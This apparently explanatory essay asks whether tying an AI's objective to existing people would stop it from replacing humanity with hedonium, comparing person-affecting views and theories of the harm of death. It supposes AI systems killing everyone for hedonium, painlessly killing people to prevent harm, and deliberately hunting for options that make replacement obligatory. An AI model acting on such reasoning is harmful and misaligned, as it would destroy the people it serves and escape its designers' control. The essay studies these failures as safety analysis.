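# Would an AI bound to serve existing people be barred from replacing them with hedonium?

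## The case for converting people into hedonium, and the proposed safeguard

Hedonium is a hypothetical arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure possible per unit of energy or mass. An AI far more capable than people, told to maximize total happiness, would have a reason to turn everything within its reach into hedonium, including human bodies. One proposed safeguard ties the AI's objective to the interests of people who already exist, so that happiness in newly made minds cannot make up for their loss. Whether this would work depends mostly on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, and on theories of what makes someone the same person over time.

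### Hedonium and utilitronium

"Utilitronium" seems to be the older word. It echoes "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computation as possible. An editor started an entry for it on the wiki of LessWrong (2010), a forum about reasoning and AI, noting that Wikipedia had nothing on the idea but that some comments on the forum mentioned it. It is not clear who coined the word. In its general sense, it means whatever matter best serves a given utility function, the numerical score that an agent tries to raise. According to Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium*, utilitronium is paperclips for an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, and no uniform material would be best for more complex values.

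*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012) uses "hedonium" for computronium tuned to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its painful counterpart. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits that essay with introducing the term "hedonium". LessWrong contributors were already using "orgasmium" for much the same thing by January 2011, and one of them wanted to distinguish it from utilitronium because utilitronium need not feel anything.

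Hedonium would be something like a reward circuit that is permanently on, and not much like a happy person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI might make it in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in *Hedonium*, a page of quotations. The AI builds computers, runs digital minds on them in states of euphoria, and then reduces the computation they need. It leaves out memory, perception, language and planning, which aren't needed for the pleasure itself. It simulates the rest coarsely, looks up stored results for computations that keep recurring, and lets many minds share most of their machinery.

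An AI could replace people with hedonium or convert them into it. Replacement means ending existing beings and using their matter or resources to create others with more welfare. Conversion means altering an existing being until it resembles hedonium, whether or not it is still the same being at the end. If only total welfare matters, the difference is unimportant, and writers often use "convert" for both.

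### The argument, premise by premise

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Total utilitarianism is the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of welfare, and its hedonistic form identifies welfare with pleasure minus pain. The argument for turning people into hedonium needs that theory and two claims about what matter can do:

1. One outcome is better than another if the welfare in it adds up to more, and the right act is the one with the best outcome.
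2. A being's welfare is its pleasure minus its pain.
3. It makes no difference who has the welfare, or whether they would have existed anyway.
4. Suitably arranged matter can feel pleasure.
5. Such matter yields more pleasure from the same resources than people do.

It follows that anyone who can ought to put all available resources into hedonium, including those that make up and sustain human beings. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, accepts that a classical utilitarian seems committed to this, for both humans and other animals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise concludes from Bostrom's scenario that an AI acting on hedonistic utilitarianism would kill everyone, because human brains are far from the best use of their matter.

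The first premise leaves no room for even a small exception. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested letting the AI use almost the whole accessible universe for hedonium while keeping the Milky Way for people and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure, so the fraction lost would be tiny. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the fraction is irrelevant because the decision to keep the preserve affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the utilitarian's own measure that is an enormous wrong, however much hedonium there is elsewhere. Häggström also wants a preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with taking utilitarianism seriously. He seems right about that, so anyone who wants the preserve needs a reason other than the total amount of pleasure.

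Hedonism, the second premise, is one of three main theories of welfare. The other two, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes them, identify welfare with getting what one wants or with having the items on a list of objective goods. Rejecting hedonism would rule out hedonium as the ideal material, but people would still be under threat from other super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. Hedonium is the extreme case. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which uses the term, describes routes to such beings on every major theory. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a designer could build minds whose desires take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers refuse to count desires as odd as that, but a digital mind could also have ordinary desires, for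 love or knowledge or company, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. If welfare includes friendship and achievement, a mind that never tires or loses interest could have more of both than people do.

Shulman and Bostrom openly assume that matter outside a living brain can feel, which nobody has shown to be true. The assumption matters because, in the manufacturing process Bostrom describes, the AI takes every shortcut that leaves pleasure intact by its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the AI destroys everyone and produces nothing of value by any standard. This is a strong reason not to let an AI try, but it doesn't refute the argument itself, which would stand again as soon as somebody got the definition right.

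The case for the last premise rests on evolution and on hardware. Natural selection has limited human pleasure. People enjoy food less once they are full, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other rewards. Shulman and Bostrom add that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances as much, so evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. An engineer would face no such limit. Digital minds may also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would give 120 times as much lived time, even before anyone tuned the minds for pleasure or sped them up.

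Estimates on a cosmic scale give much larger ratios. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars and that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each. If a human brain requires 10¹⁷ operations per second, that could support roughly 10³⁸ simulated lives a century. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the figure is 10²³. The simulated figure is a million billion times larger, even though the simulated lives are ordinary human ones that aren't designed for bliss.

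All of this is extrapolation, and some of it is disputed. Shulman argued in the 2012 essay that pleasure should take no more energy to produce than pain. A commenter objected that severe pain is easy to induce in a nervous system and pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that this difference is a product of evolution and that artificial minds need not inherit it. Knutsson (2017) also disputes Shulman's claims about energy, but accepts that beings could be produced who each feel more pleasure than any human can. The argument for hedonium does not depend on who is right about pain. It requires only a material that is better at producing pleasure than people are, and people did not evolve for that purpose.

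### Eight billion people against their weight in hedonium

Suppose 8 billion people are alive and each can expect 1,000 units of welfare over the rest of their life, for a total of 8 trillion. Suppose also that an AI could use the same resources to make hedonium with 1,000 times that total, but doing so would kill the people.

| Welfare from now on, in trillions of units | Keep the people | Replace them with hedonium |
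|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 8 | 0 |
| Hedonium | 0 | 8,000 |
| **Sum over everyone** | **8** | **8,000** |
| **Sum over existing people only** | **8** | **0** |

An AI that adds up everyone's welfare would replace the people and count a gain of 7,992 trillion. It would make the same choice if the factor were any number above one instead of 1,000. *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (richard_ngo, 2019), a post on an online forum of utilitarians and their critics, presents Simon Knutsson's thought experiment "Suboptimal Earth". In it, someone can kill all humans and replace them with new beings, which would increase total well-being, though possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

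An AI that adds up only the welfare of existing people would keep them instead. The hedonium does not exist when the AI makes its choice, so its 8,000 trillion units of welfare get a weight of zero. Replacing the people therefore scores zero, while keeping them scores 8 trillion. Hedonium with a million times more welfare would still score zero.

### What the safeguard denies and what it leaves standing

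The last row of the table is based on what philosophers call person-affecting views. On these views, the moral importance of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, and adding happy people to the world is not in itself a gain. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Impersonal views, such as total utilitarianism, instead rank outcomes by the welfare they contain, whoever has it. There are several person-affecting views, and they differ on cases like this one.

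The safeguard therefore denies only part of the third premise. The welfare of beings that the AI's choice would create no longer counts in favour of that choice, but a unit of welfare still counts the same whichever existing person gets it. If one existing person came to draw far more welfare from resources than the rest, an AI that summed welfare over existing people would have a reason to give that person nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty for utilitarianism in 1974 with the "utility monster", a being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by it. The difficulty remains when the sum is restricted to existing people, although only one of them could then be the monster.

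The safeguard leaves the other premises in place, including the second, that welfare is pleasure. If that is true, an AI that serves existing people has a reason to give them as much pleasure as it can. Unaltered human brains can feel relatively little pleasure, so the AI would do better by rebuilding them. It also has a reason to claim unused matter. It no longer has a reason to turn distant stars into hedonium for its own sake, but as Bostrom observed in 2003, living people might use resources on that scale to expand their mental capacities and lengthen their lives, and it is not obvious that the benefit would diminish. So the safeguard deals with replacement in the example, where the people die and other minds get the pleasure, but not with conversion, where the people themselves are rebuilt.

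### A mandate is not a moral theory

Someone can adopt the safeguard without believing that only existing people matter, because the safeguard is part of an AI's mandate, not a moral theory. A moral theory is an account of what makes outcomes better or acts right. A mandate is the objective and limits that designers give an AI, including whose interests it serves. Its beneficiaries are the beings whose interests it counts for their own sake. A trustee can manage a fund for named heirs without thinking that other people's lives are worthless, and designers can likewise leave beings out of an AI's mandate without thinking that their lives are worthless.

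Several writers on AI have relied on reasons of this kind in choosing whom or what a system should serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an advanced AI do what existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought faster. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends it largely as something people can settle on while they still disagree about morality. Because the proposal refers to people's considered wishes and not directly to their welfare, beings whose own wishes don't count could still benefit if the people whose wishes do count cared about them. Shulman and Bostrom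 think that protecting humans' property and privileges in a world full of digital minds could be defensible as a practical compromise, whether or not it is best at the level of fundamental theory.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that on a strict person-affecting view nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject the view for that reason. This is a counterexample to the view as a moral theory, but for an AI's mandate to serve existing people it is a drawback that designers can weigh against the risk of replacement and perhaps address in some other way. This defence of the mandate weakens as the AI gains power, because if one system controls most of what happens, anyone its mandate leaves out may have no other protector.

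A mandate also works only if designers can decide what goals the AI will keep. Häggström describes three philosophical claims that would together rule this out: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. If all three held and hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI would drop its mandate and make hedonium. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold. If they don't, designers can choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, and the wording of the mandate matters a great deal.

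### What the wording has to settle

The designers' choice of person-affecting view matters, because Bostrom's own formulations differ over who counts. The 2003 paper describes a person-affecting utilitarianism with obligations both to people who exist now and to those who will come to exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers several perspectives, including one that focuses on the interests of existing people. Minds made of hedonium will come to exist if the AI makes them. The 2003 paper keeps such minds from counting in favour of their own creation by adding that an action's effect on which people will exist gives no general reason to take it. A mandate that used the broader wording without that proviso might again give the AI a reason to create hedonium.

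The safeguard also depends on how strict the priority for existing people is. Shulman and Bostrom mention a milder position that gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. In the example above, suppose that new minds count for a hundredth as much as existing people. The hedonium is then worth 80 trillion units and existing people 8 trillion, so the AI replaces everyone. To protect them, the weight on new minds would have to be less than one in a thousand. In general, if hedonium yields *k* times as much welfare as people do, the AI replaces them at any weight above 1/*k*. If *k* were anything like the ratio between Bostrom's two estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, only a weight of practically zero would protect them.

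A mandate to serve "existing people" has to specify whether its beneficiaries are the people alive on a particular date or whoever is alive when the AI acts. The second group would include any digital minds created before then. Shulman and Bostrom note that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications that come from person-affecting principles drop away, and a simple utilitarian would give them everything.

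A list of names is also no use without a rule for telling whether each person on it still exists. Pearce suggests that utilitronium appeals to almost no one partly because, intuitively, the bliss "wouldn't be me". A large rise in a person's everyday happiness seems different, since it would leave most of their memories and values in place. Pearce is unsure whether the self survives even that, or whether its survival matters. An AI that serves existing people would have to stop somewhere between making them much happier and turning them into utilitronium, if it has a reason to stop at all. Where it should stop depends on what makes the altered being the same beneficiary as the original person.

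## Which person-affecting views forbid replacement

Philosophers have developed several person-affecting views, and most of them would let an AI replace everyone alive once its options are varied enough. The example of 8 billion people and their weight in hedonium hides this, because it has only two options and no future generations. Michael St. Jules's essay *Repugnance and replacement* offers a harder test, with three futures to choose from:

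| Welfare over a whole life | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 each |
| 1 trillion future humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | never exist |
| 10 trillion artificial minds | never exist | 1 each | 10,000 each |
| 1 trillion more artificial minds | never exist | never exist | 10,000 each |
| **Total** | **1.0 × 10¹⁵** | **2.0 × 10¹⁵** | **1.1 × 10¹⁷** |

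In A+ the artificial minds serve the humans and have lives barely worth living. In B the present humans die early, and the minds that take over are not uploaded copies of them. A total utilitarian would choose B, which contains more than fifty times as much welfare as A+ and about a hundred times as much as A.

### Presentism and necessitarianism

Presentism counts only the people alive at the time of the choice, while necessitarianism counts only the people who would exist whichever option the agent takes. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) restates two of Narveson's arguments for giving no weight to the good lives an agent might create. The first is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for that person, but someone who never exists has no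 level of welfare. The second is that people owe the duty to promote welfare to those whose welfare it is, and nobody can breach a duty to a person who never exists.

The two views differ over people who are not yet alive but will exist whatever the agent does. A necessitarian counts them, since the agent can make their lives better or worse. The three futures contain no such people. The future humans are missing from B and the artificial minds from A, so only the 8 billion present humans exist in all three. The sums are therefore the same on both views: 8 trillion in A, 16 trillion in A+ and 0.08 trillion in B. Both views rank A+ first and B last.

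If A is not available, presentism still recommends A+, but necessitarianism requires B. The 10 trillion artificial minds exist in both A+ and B, so a necessitarian now has to count them. A+ is worth 26 trillion to the humans and minds who exist either way, and B is worth about 100,000 trillion. Under necessitarianism, the present humans are therefore safe only while the AI could still bring about a future without those minds.

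St. Jules thinks A+ is the wrong choice even when all three futures are available. Once the 10 trillion minds exist, they could fairly object that the humans kept nearly everything. If the humans choose A instead, they give up some welfare, but no one else exists to object.

### Weak actualism

Actualists think that what matters is how things go for actual people. Who is actual depends on what the agent does, so they need a rule about whose interests to count. Caspar Hare distinguished two rules in *Voices from Another World* (2007). Strong actualists judge every option by its effects on the people who exist given what the agent in fact does. Weak actualists judge each option by its effects on the people who would exist if the agent took it.

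Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* gives a case that shows why someone might prefer weak actualism. An agent must create one of two people, who would be equally miserable. According to strong actualism, whichever one the agent creates, the right act was to create the other. A right act is always available, but it would not be right if the agent performed it. Weak actualism avoids this problem because whether an option is right does not depend on whether the agent takes it.

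Of the three futures, weak actualism permits only B. It forbids A because A+ is better for everyone who would live in A. It forbids A+ because the 10 trillion minds there would each gain 9,999 units from B, and together that is about fifty times what the humans in A+ would lose, if never existing counts as zero. It permits B because B is by far the best future for those who would live in it, taken together. Present humans count here too, but there are only 8 billion of them, against 11 trillion artificial minds.

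Even when A and B are the only options, weak actualism permits both, since each is best for its own inhabitants. Strong actualism is no safer, since B is the only one of the three futures that an AI could choose without its choice turning out to be wrong. Hare argues against actualism in the 2007 paper.

### Harm minimization and the option nobody takes

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, judges options by how far people fall short of what they could have had. A person's peak is the most welfare they get in any available outcome, with non-existence counted as zero. An option's harm is the total shortfall from these peaks among everyone who would exist in it, and an option is permissible if no other option does less harm. A happy new person who is at their peak adds no harm, so nobody has to create happy people, but there is a reason against creating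 a miserable person, whose welfare below zero adds harm.

Suppose first that A and B are the only options, and that we can compare an individual's welfare in one future only with that same individual's welfare in another. Everyone in A is at their peak, so A does no harm. In B the artificial minds are at their peak, but 8 billion humans get 10 instead of 1,000. B therefore does a harm of 8 billion × 990, or 7.92 × 10¹², so the AI must choose A.

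With A+ available, the peak for every human rises from 1,000 to 2,000:

| Harm when all three are available | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present humans | 8.0 × 10¹² | 0 | 1.592 × 10¹³ |
| Future humans | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0 | none exist |
| Artificial minds | none exist | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0 |
| **Total harm** | **1.008 × 10¹⁵** | **1.0 × 10¹⁷** | **1.592 × 10¹³** |

Now the AI must choose B, even though A and B have not changed and the AI does not choose A+, which does the most harm of the three.

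The reversal comes from the trillion future humans, who now fall 1,000 units short of their peak in A but can't fall short of anything in B because they never exist there. A is still less harmful than B for the present humans, by 990 units a head, or 7.92 × 10¹² in total. A shortfall shared among a trillion people outweighs that total if it is more than 7.92 units each, so the added option doesn't have to be much better for them. If A+ offered the humans 1,008 units instead of 2,000, the AI would still have to kill the present humans.

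This matters for an AI because inventing options is part of what makes it useful, and what it must do depends on which options it has thought of, including ones it will never carry out. It might think of A+ while honestly looking for ways to help people, reject it as cruel to the artificial minds, and find that replacement had become obligatory. An AI that already preferred B could look for such an option on purpose. Thinking of more options can also help. A fourth future that gave the humans 2,000 each with no artificial minds would do no harm, and the AI would have to choose it. But a fifth, with badly treated minds and 16 more units for each human, would make B obligatory again.

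Defenders of such views do not regard it as a flaw in itself that an option's permissibility depends on what else is available. Broome describes a couple who could have a child with a welfare of 2, have the same child with a welfare of 1, or have no child. Having the child at 1 is permissible if the better life is impossible, but wrong if it is possible. Having no child is permissible either way. Meacham argues that any theory must allow this kind of dependence if it respects common intuitions about adding people and always leaves some option permissible.

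Derek Parfit accepted this for acts. In a case from his *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), nobody has to save a stranger at great risk to themselves, but someone who could save two strangers at the same risk would be wrong to save only one.

These examples are convincing partly because the agent is allowed to choose the added option. The couple can give the child the better life, and the rescuer can save both strangers. The future humans' complaint against A, however, is that they could have had 2,000 each, which was possible only in A+, and the view forbids A+. If the AI ruled out A+ first and then recalculated the harms, it would choose A.

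### Dasgupta's two steps

The economist Partha Dasgupta's theory rules out some options before comparing the rest. In Broome's account, it first sorts the options into groups with the same population and keeps only those with the highest total welfare in each group. The people making the decision then compare the remaining options, giving their own welfare full weight and outsiders' welfare a smaller weight, which may be zero. Someone might adopt this theory because it fits the common intuition that nobody has to have children, but anyone who does should not give them a much worse life than they could have had.

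How the view applies to the three futures depends on what "the same population" means. A+ and B each have a population of 11.008 trillion. If the first step groups options by population size, it eliminates A+ in favor of B. Of the remaining two, A is better for the 8 billion present humans, so the view favors A.

If the first step groups options by identity, A+ and B belong to different groups, because only A+ contains the future humans and only B contains the last trillion minds. Neither eliminates the other, and A+ is best for the present humans. St. Jules says this narrow version also selects A, but the essay's own definition of it leads to A+.

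Broome found the same problem in a family of four. Parents with one child are considering a second, and could divide their resources equally between the children or favor the first. If the second child would be the same either way, the equal division eliminates the unequal one, and the parents should not have the second child. If the unequal plan would involve a different second child, it survives, and the theory recommends it. Broome thinks the two cases deserve the same answer, which means grouping the options by number of people. But Dasgupta favored the existing population because members of a community have special claims on one another, and people grouped only by number are not a community. Broome concludes that the theory lacks a foundation. This objection is serious for the theory as moral philosophy, but less so for a rule in an AI's mandate, because designers could adopt the procedure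 for its results.

Dasgupta did not share the intuition that creating good lives is neutral, and giving outsiders' welfare more than a negligible weight favors B again. When A and B are the remaining options, the present humans are safe only if an outsider's welfare counts for less than about 1/14,000 as much as theirs.

An AI could also eliminate A in the first step, when the options are grouped by number of people, by designing a smaller version of B. In this version, the present humans still die early, but only 1 trillion artificial minds replace them, each with a welfare of 10,000. It contains exactly as many people as A and about ten times the total welfare, so it eliminates A. If B and its smaller version are the only options left, the AI has to replace everyone.

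This maneuver fails against one kind of future, in which the present humans live out their lives and the AI makes sure that nobody else ever comes into existence. The population is then exactly the people alive now. Since they belong to the population of every other future too, any future with the same number of people must have the same people, and a replacement with extra minds can't be in that group. If outsiders get no weight, the second step can never select anything worse for present people as a whole than the best future of this kind. That protects them from replacement, though it may leave them without descendants.

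### Thomas's views and the cycle among the three futures

Several of these views have a problem because their pairwise comparisons form a cycle, in which each future loses to another and none is best. Each comparison counts only the people who exist in both futures. A+ beats A by 1.0 × 10¹⁵, which is what the humans gain. B beats A+ by 1.0 × 10¹⁷, most of which is the gain to the 10 trillion minds. A beats B by 7.92 × 10¹², which is what the present humans would lose.

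Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, looks for a complete theory of the Asymmetry, the view that people ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. As St. Jules explains, Thomas handles cycles with the Schulze or "beatpath" method from voting theory. Under this method, one future can defeat another indirectly through a chain of wins, and the chain is as strong as its weakest win. B beats A+, which beats A, and the weaker of those two wins is 1.0 × 10¹⁵. A's direct win over B is less than a hundredth of that, so B defeats A. B also defeats A+, so the method selects B.

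Here, this method overrides the objection to killing 8 billion people because that objection has the smallest of the three numbers, though the method seems a reasonable way to count votes.

Thomas's 2023 proposal, which St. Jules also summarizes, makes it harder for one future to beat another by requiring it both to contain more total welfare and to do less harm, with harm measured between just those two futures. A+ meets both conditions against A, and B meets both against A+. Neither A nor B beats the other, because A does less harm but B contains more welfare. The AI may choose any future that no available alternative beats, so it must choose B when all three are available. If only A and B are available, it may choose either.

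### Letting a better-off person stand in for another

The views discussed so far compare a person's welfare in one future only with that same person's welfare in another. Wide person-affecting principles drop this restriction. Parfit argued that causing someone to exist benefits them if their life is worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the two outcomes contain different people. This explains why it can be worse to have a child with a short life than to wait and have a different child with a long one, which is difficult to explain on narrow views.

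Wide principles favor B even when the only alternative is A. A trillion of B's minds can stand in for A's trillion future humans, each gaining 9,000 units, for a total gain of 9 × 10¹⁵. This is more than a thousand times what the present humans lose. St. Jules does not find this very counterintuitive, since people today should accept some sacrifices for future generations whose members are not yet settled, and it is unclear why those generations have to be human. St. Jules adds that a wide view with special concern for the worse off could still favor A. For that, each unit the present humans lost would have to matter over 1,100 times as much as a unit gained by the minds that stand in for future humans.

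Parfit distinguished two ways to benefit people more, giving them a greater total benefit and giving each of them more. B clearly provides the greater total. The second standard is harder to apply because Parfit stated it for outcomes without inequality, and B is very unequal. But the average life in B is about ten times as good as the average life in A.

Meacham's finished theory is like the wide views in this respect. To deal with cases like the two children, it matches as many individuals as possible across outcomes, while keeping people who already exist matched with themselves. A's future humans then have B's minds as their counterparts and fall 9,000 short of their peak. Total harm is about 9 × 10¹⁵ in A and only 7.92 × 10¹² in B, so this version requires replacement even without A+.

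Some wide views favor replacement only in some cases. St. Jules describes a fully wide version of Dasgupta's theory that counts newcomers at their average welfare, but only as many of them as there would be in the future with the fewest newcomers. If humanity were going to have no descendants, that number would be zero and the present humans would be safe. Because a trillion descendants are expected in A, this version favors B.

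### The verdicts together

The last column of this table covers the situation in which the AI can no longer avoid creating the artificial minds.

| View | A or B | A, A+ or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | A | A+ | A+ |
| Necessitarianism | A | A+ | B |
| Weak actualism | either | B | B |
| Harm minimization, strict identity | A | B | B |
| Harm minimization, with pairing | B | B | B |
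| Dasgupta, grouped by identity | A | A+ | A+ or B* |
| Dasgupta, grouped by number | A | A | B |
| Dasgupta, fully wide | B | B | B |
| Thomas, beatpath method | A | B | B |
| Thomas, harm and total welfare | either | B | B |
| Wide Principle, by sum of benefits | B | B | B |

\* A+ if the second step counts present people, B if it counts everyone who exists in both futures.

### Which of them could serve as a safeguard

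Presentism is the only view here that rejects B in every column. It ranks two futures by how good they are for people alive now, and adding or removing a third future doesn't affect that ranking. An AI that comes up with new options can therefore displace the best plan for present people only by finding one that is better for them as a whole. This makes presentism the most reliable basis for a ban on replacement, at least for a single choice. It may not hold for a series of choices, because the set of people alive can change from one choice to the next.

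A presentist AI would give no weight to people who don't yet exist. It would give up the trillion future humans to make each living person very slightly better off. It would also create any number of miserable minds if that helped, which is worse than the unfairness of A+. St. Jules suggests adding the welfare of people with bad lives to the sum, whether or not they would exist anyway. That would stop the AI from creating misery for small gains, but it weakens the protection against replacement. Suppose that one in a hundred of A's future humans had a life at −1,000. Their misery would total −10 trillion, outweighing the 8 trillion that A is worth to present people, and the AI would prefer B to A. St. Jules also mentions a milder rule under which good new lives can cancel out bad ones but never count as a gain. The AI would still choose A under that rule.

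Necessitarianism counts only people who exist in every available future. It protects present humans as well as presentism does, as long as the AI has the option of creating nobody. Adding options can only shorten the list of people who count, and present humans always stay on it. Removing options can weaken their protection, because the list can then grow. Unlike presentism, necessitarianism also gives weight to future people whose existence is already certain.

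Dasgupta's theory is the best of the three at preventing the creation of an underclass, since it can eliminate A+ for the sake of the minds in it. But it can protect the living only if it gives outsiders practically zero weight, and even then it may do so only by keeping anyone else from being born. The remaining views are attractive as accounts of having children or of duties to later generations, but none would be safe as people's only protection against an AI that could make happier minds.

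Designers could use presentism this way without claiming that B would be a worse outcome. Parfit thought it defensible, as a view about how to act, that people ought to give some benefits to those who exist now rather than greater benefits to future people, even if the result is worse overall. Parents may likewise save their own child instead of several strangers. But Parfit also warned that if each generation acts this way, they may together make life worse and worse for those who come later. An AI that served only existing people would pose the same risk, and would have far more power to make later lives worse.

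## Whether painless replacement harms the person replaced, and how much that harm weighs

Turning living people into hedonium need not hurt them, so presentism protects them from replacement only if they lose something by dying. An AI could put everyone to sleep first, so that nobody felt fear or pain and nobody survived to grieve. The example of 8 billion people gives replacement a score of zero on the assumption that people who die painlessly are worse off because they miss the welfare they would have had.

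### What a painless death takes away

The "harm thesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls it, is the claim that death can harm the individual who dies. The usual argument for it is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel set out in 1970. On this account, if a person would have had more welfare in total by living longer, death harms them by the difference, whether or not they feel anything.

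On this account, the harm varies greatly with the life the person would otherwise have had. A woman of 30 with fifty good years ahead loses more than a man of 90 with two. If an AI would have kept someone young for centuries, killing them deprives them of those centuries. Someone whose last months would be nothing but agony benefits from an earlier death, whether they want it or not. Some philosophers also discount the loss when a person has only weak psychological ties to their later self.

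Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies. In his view, everything good or bad for a person lies in experience, and the dead experience nothing. Death comes only when the person no longer exists, so there is no one left for it to harm.

Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies. If designers agreed and told an AI to prevent harm to existing people, the AI would be dangerous even if it had no interest in hedonium. A toothache would count as harm, but a painless death would not, so the AI could prevent all future toothaches by painlessly killing everyone.

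Deprivationists reply that death is bad because the person would otherwise have had a better life, not because it is bad in itself, as pain is. Even a hedonist can accept this, since a life with less pleasure is worse even if the person never feels the loss. Nagel went further and argued that some misfortunes are never experienced. His example was an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him.

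Epicurus's argument also raises the puzzle of when a dead person is worse off. Luper distinguishes the question of when it is true that an event is bad for someone from the question of when the event is bad for them. If it is ever true that stubbing a toe was bad for its owner, it is eternally true, but the stubbing is bad for the owner only while it hurts. An AI that compares whole lives needs to answer only the first question, because it can compare how much welfare each life would contain without knowing when the loss occurs.

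The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another puzzle, which goes back to the Roman poet Lucretius. People rarely mind having missed the centuries before their birth. If those centuries don't matter, why should the years after death? Perhaps people are biased toward the future. In any case, an AI can't make anyone's life start earlier, so it only has to decide about the years people would lose by dying.

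Defenders of person-affecting views need a good answer to Epicurus's claim that death does not harm the person who dies, because part of their own case resembles his. If people who never exist have no level of welfare, as Narveson argued, the dead don't seem to have one either. But a woman who dies at 40 has had a life, and it can be compared with the eighty-year life she might have had. A mind that nobody creates has no life in that outcome to compare. This difference seems to let designers consistently hold that killing someone harms that person greatly and that declining to create someone harms nobody.

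### Singer's replaceability argument

Even if death is a serious loss to the one who dies, a gain to someone else might make up for it. Peter Singer discussed this possibility in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and hatches another that will be just as happy and would not otherwise have existed. If only total welfare matters, the second hen's life makes up for the loss of the first. The argument for hedonium is the same, except that the replacement is far happier.

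Singer applied the argument only to beings that are conscious but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. He exempted persons, meaning rational and self-aware beings, because they have desires about their own future and killing them defeats those desires. Satisfying the desires of a replacement does not satisfy those of the person killed. On Singer's account, chimpanzees may well be persons but newborn babies are not, so an AI that adopted his exemption would leave babies unprotected.

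The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in a 1980 review that desires look as replaceable as pleasures. If satisfied desires are good, then creating a new being with more of them should make up for a dead person's frustrated ones. Singer answered in the second edition with a "moral ledger", in which creating a desire counts as a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit. Creating beings with desires and then satisfying them therefore does no net good. Taken literally, this makes almost every life a net loss, because nearly everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied. In the 2011 edition Singer conceded that he could not use the ledger to explain why a universe full of good lives would be better than one with no sentient beings.

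Singer later adopted hedonism, which removes the original basis for the exemption. A hedonistic utilitarian can still object, as Jeremy Bentham did, that killing people frightens the survivors. That is a reason against ordinary murder, but it doesn't apply to an AI that kills everyone at once, because no one would be left to be frightened.

Under the safeguard, the AI gets no credit for new beings, so a baby on the list of beneficiaries has the same protection from being replaced by them as a self-aware adult. The safeguard does not yet protect either from being sacrificed for other people on the list.

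### Adding up people or protecting each one

A mandate to serve existing people could tell the AI to maximize the sum of their welfare. It could also set a floor, a baseline below which the AI may not leave any existing person. Suppose the AI has three plans for the 8 billion:

| Plan | Sum of existing people's welfare | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 8.0 trillion | 1,000 |
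| Kill 1 billion and use their resources to give the others 1,200 each | 8.4 trillion | 0 |
| Give everyone 1,020 | 8.16 trillion | 1,020 |

An AI that maximizes the sum kills a billion people. It counts all 1,000 units that each victim loses, as the deprivation account requires, but the survivors gain more in total. A floor of 1,000 would force the AI to choose one of the other plans, the last of which is better for everybody. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, and restricting the sum to existing people does not answer that objection.

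### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, given that it might cure aging or kill everyone. He compares launch times by adding up their effects on existing people. The paper sets aside future generations and digital minds, so it doesn't consider hedonium.

The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without the AI, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises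 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

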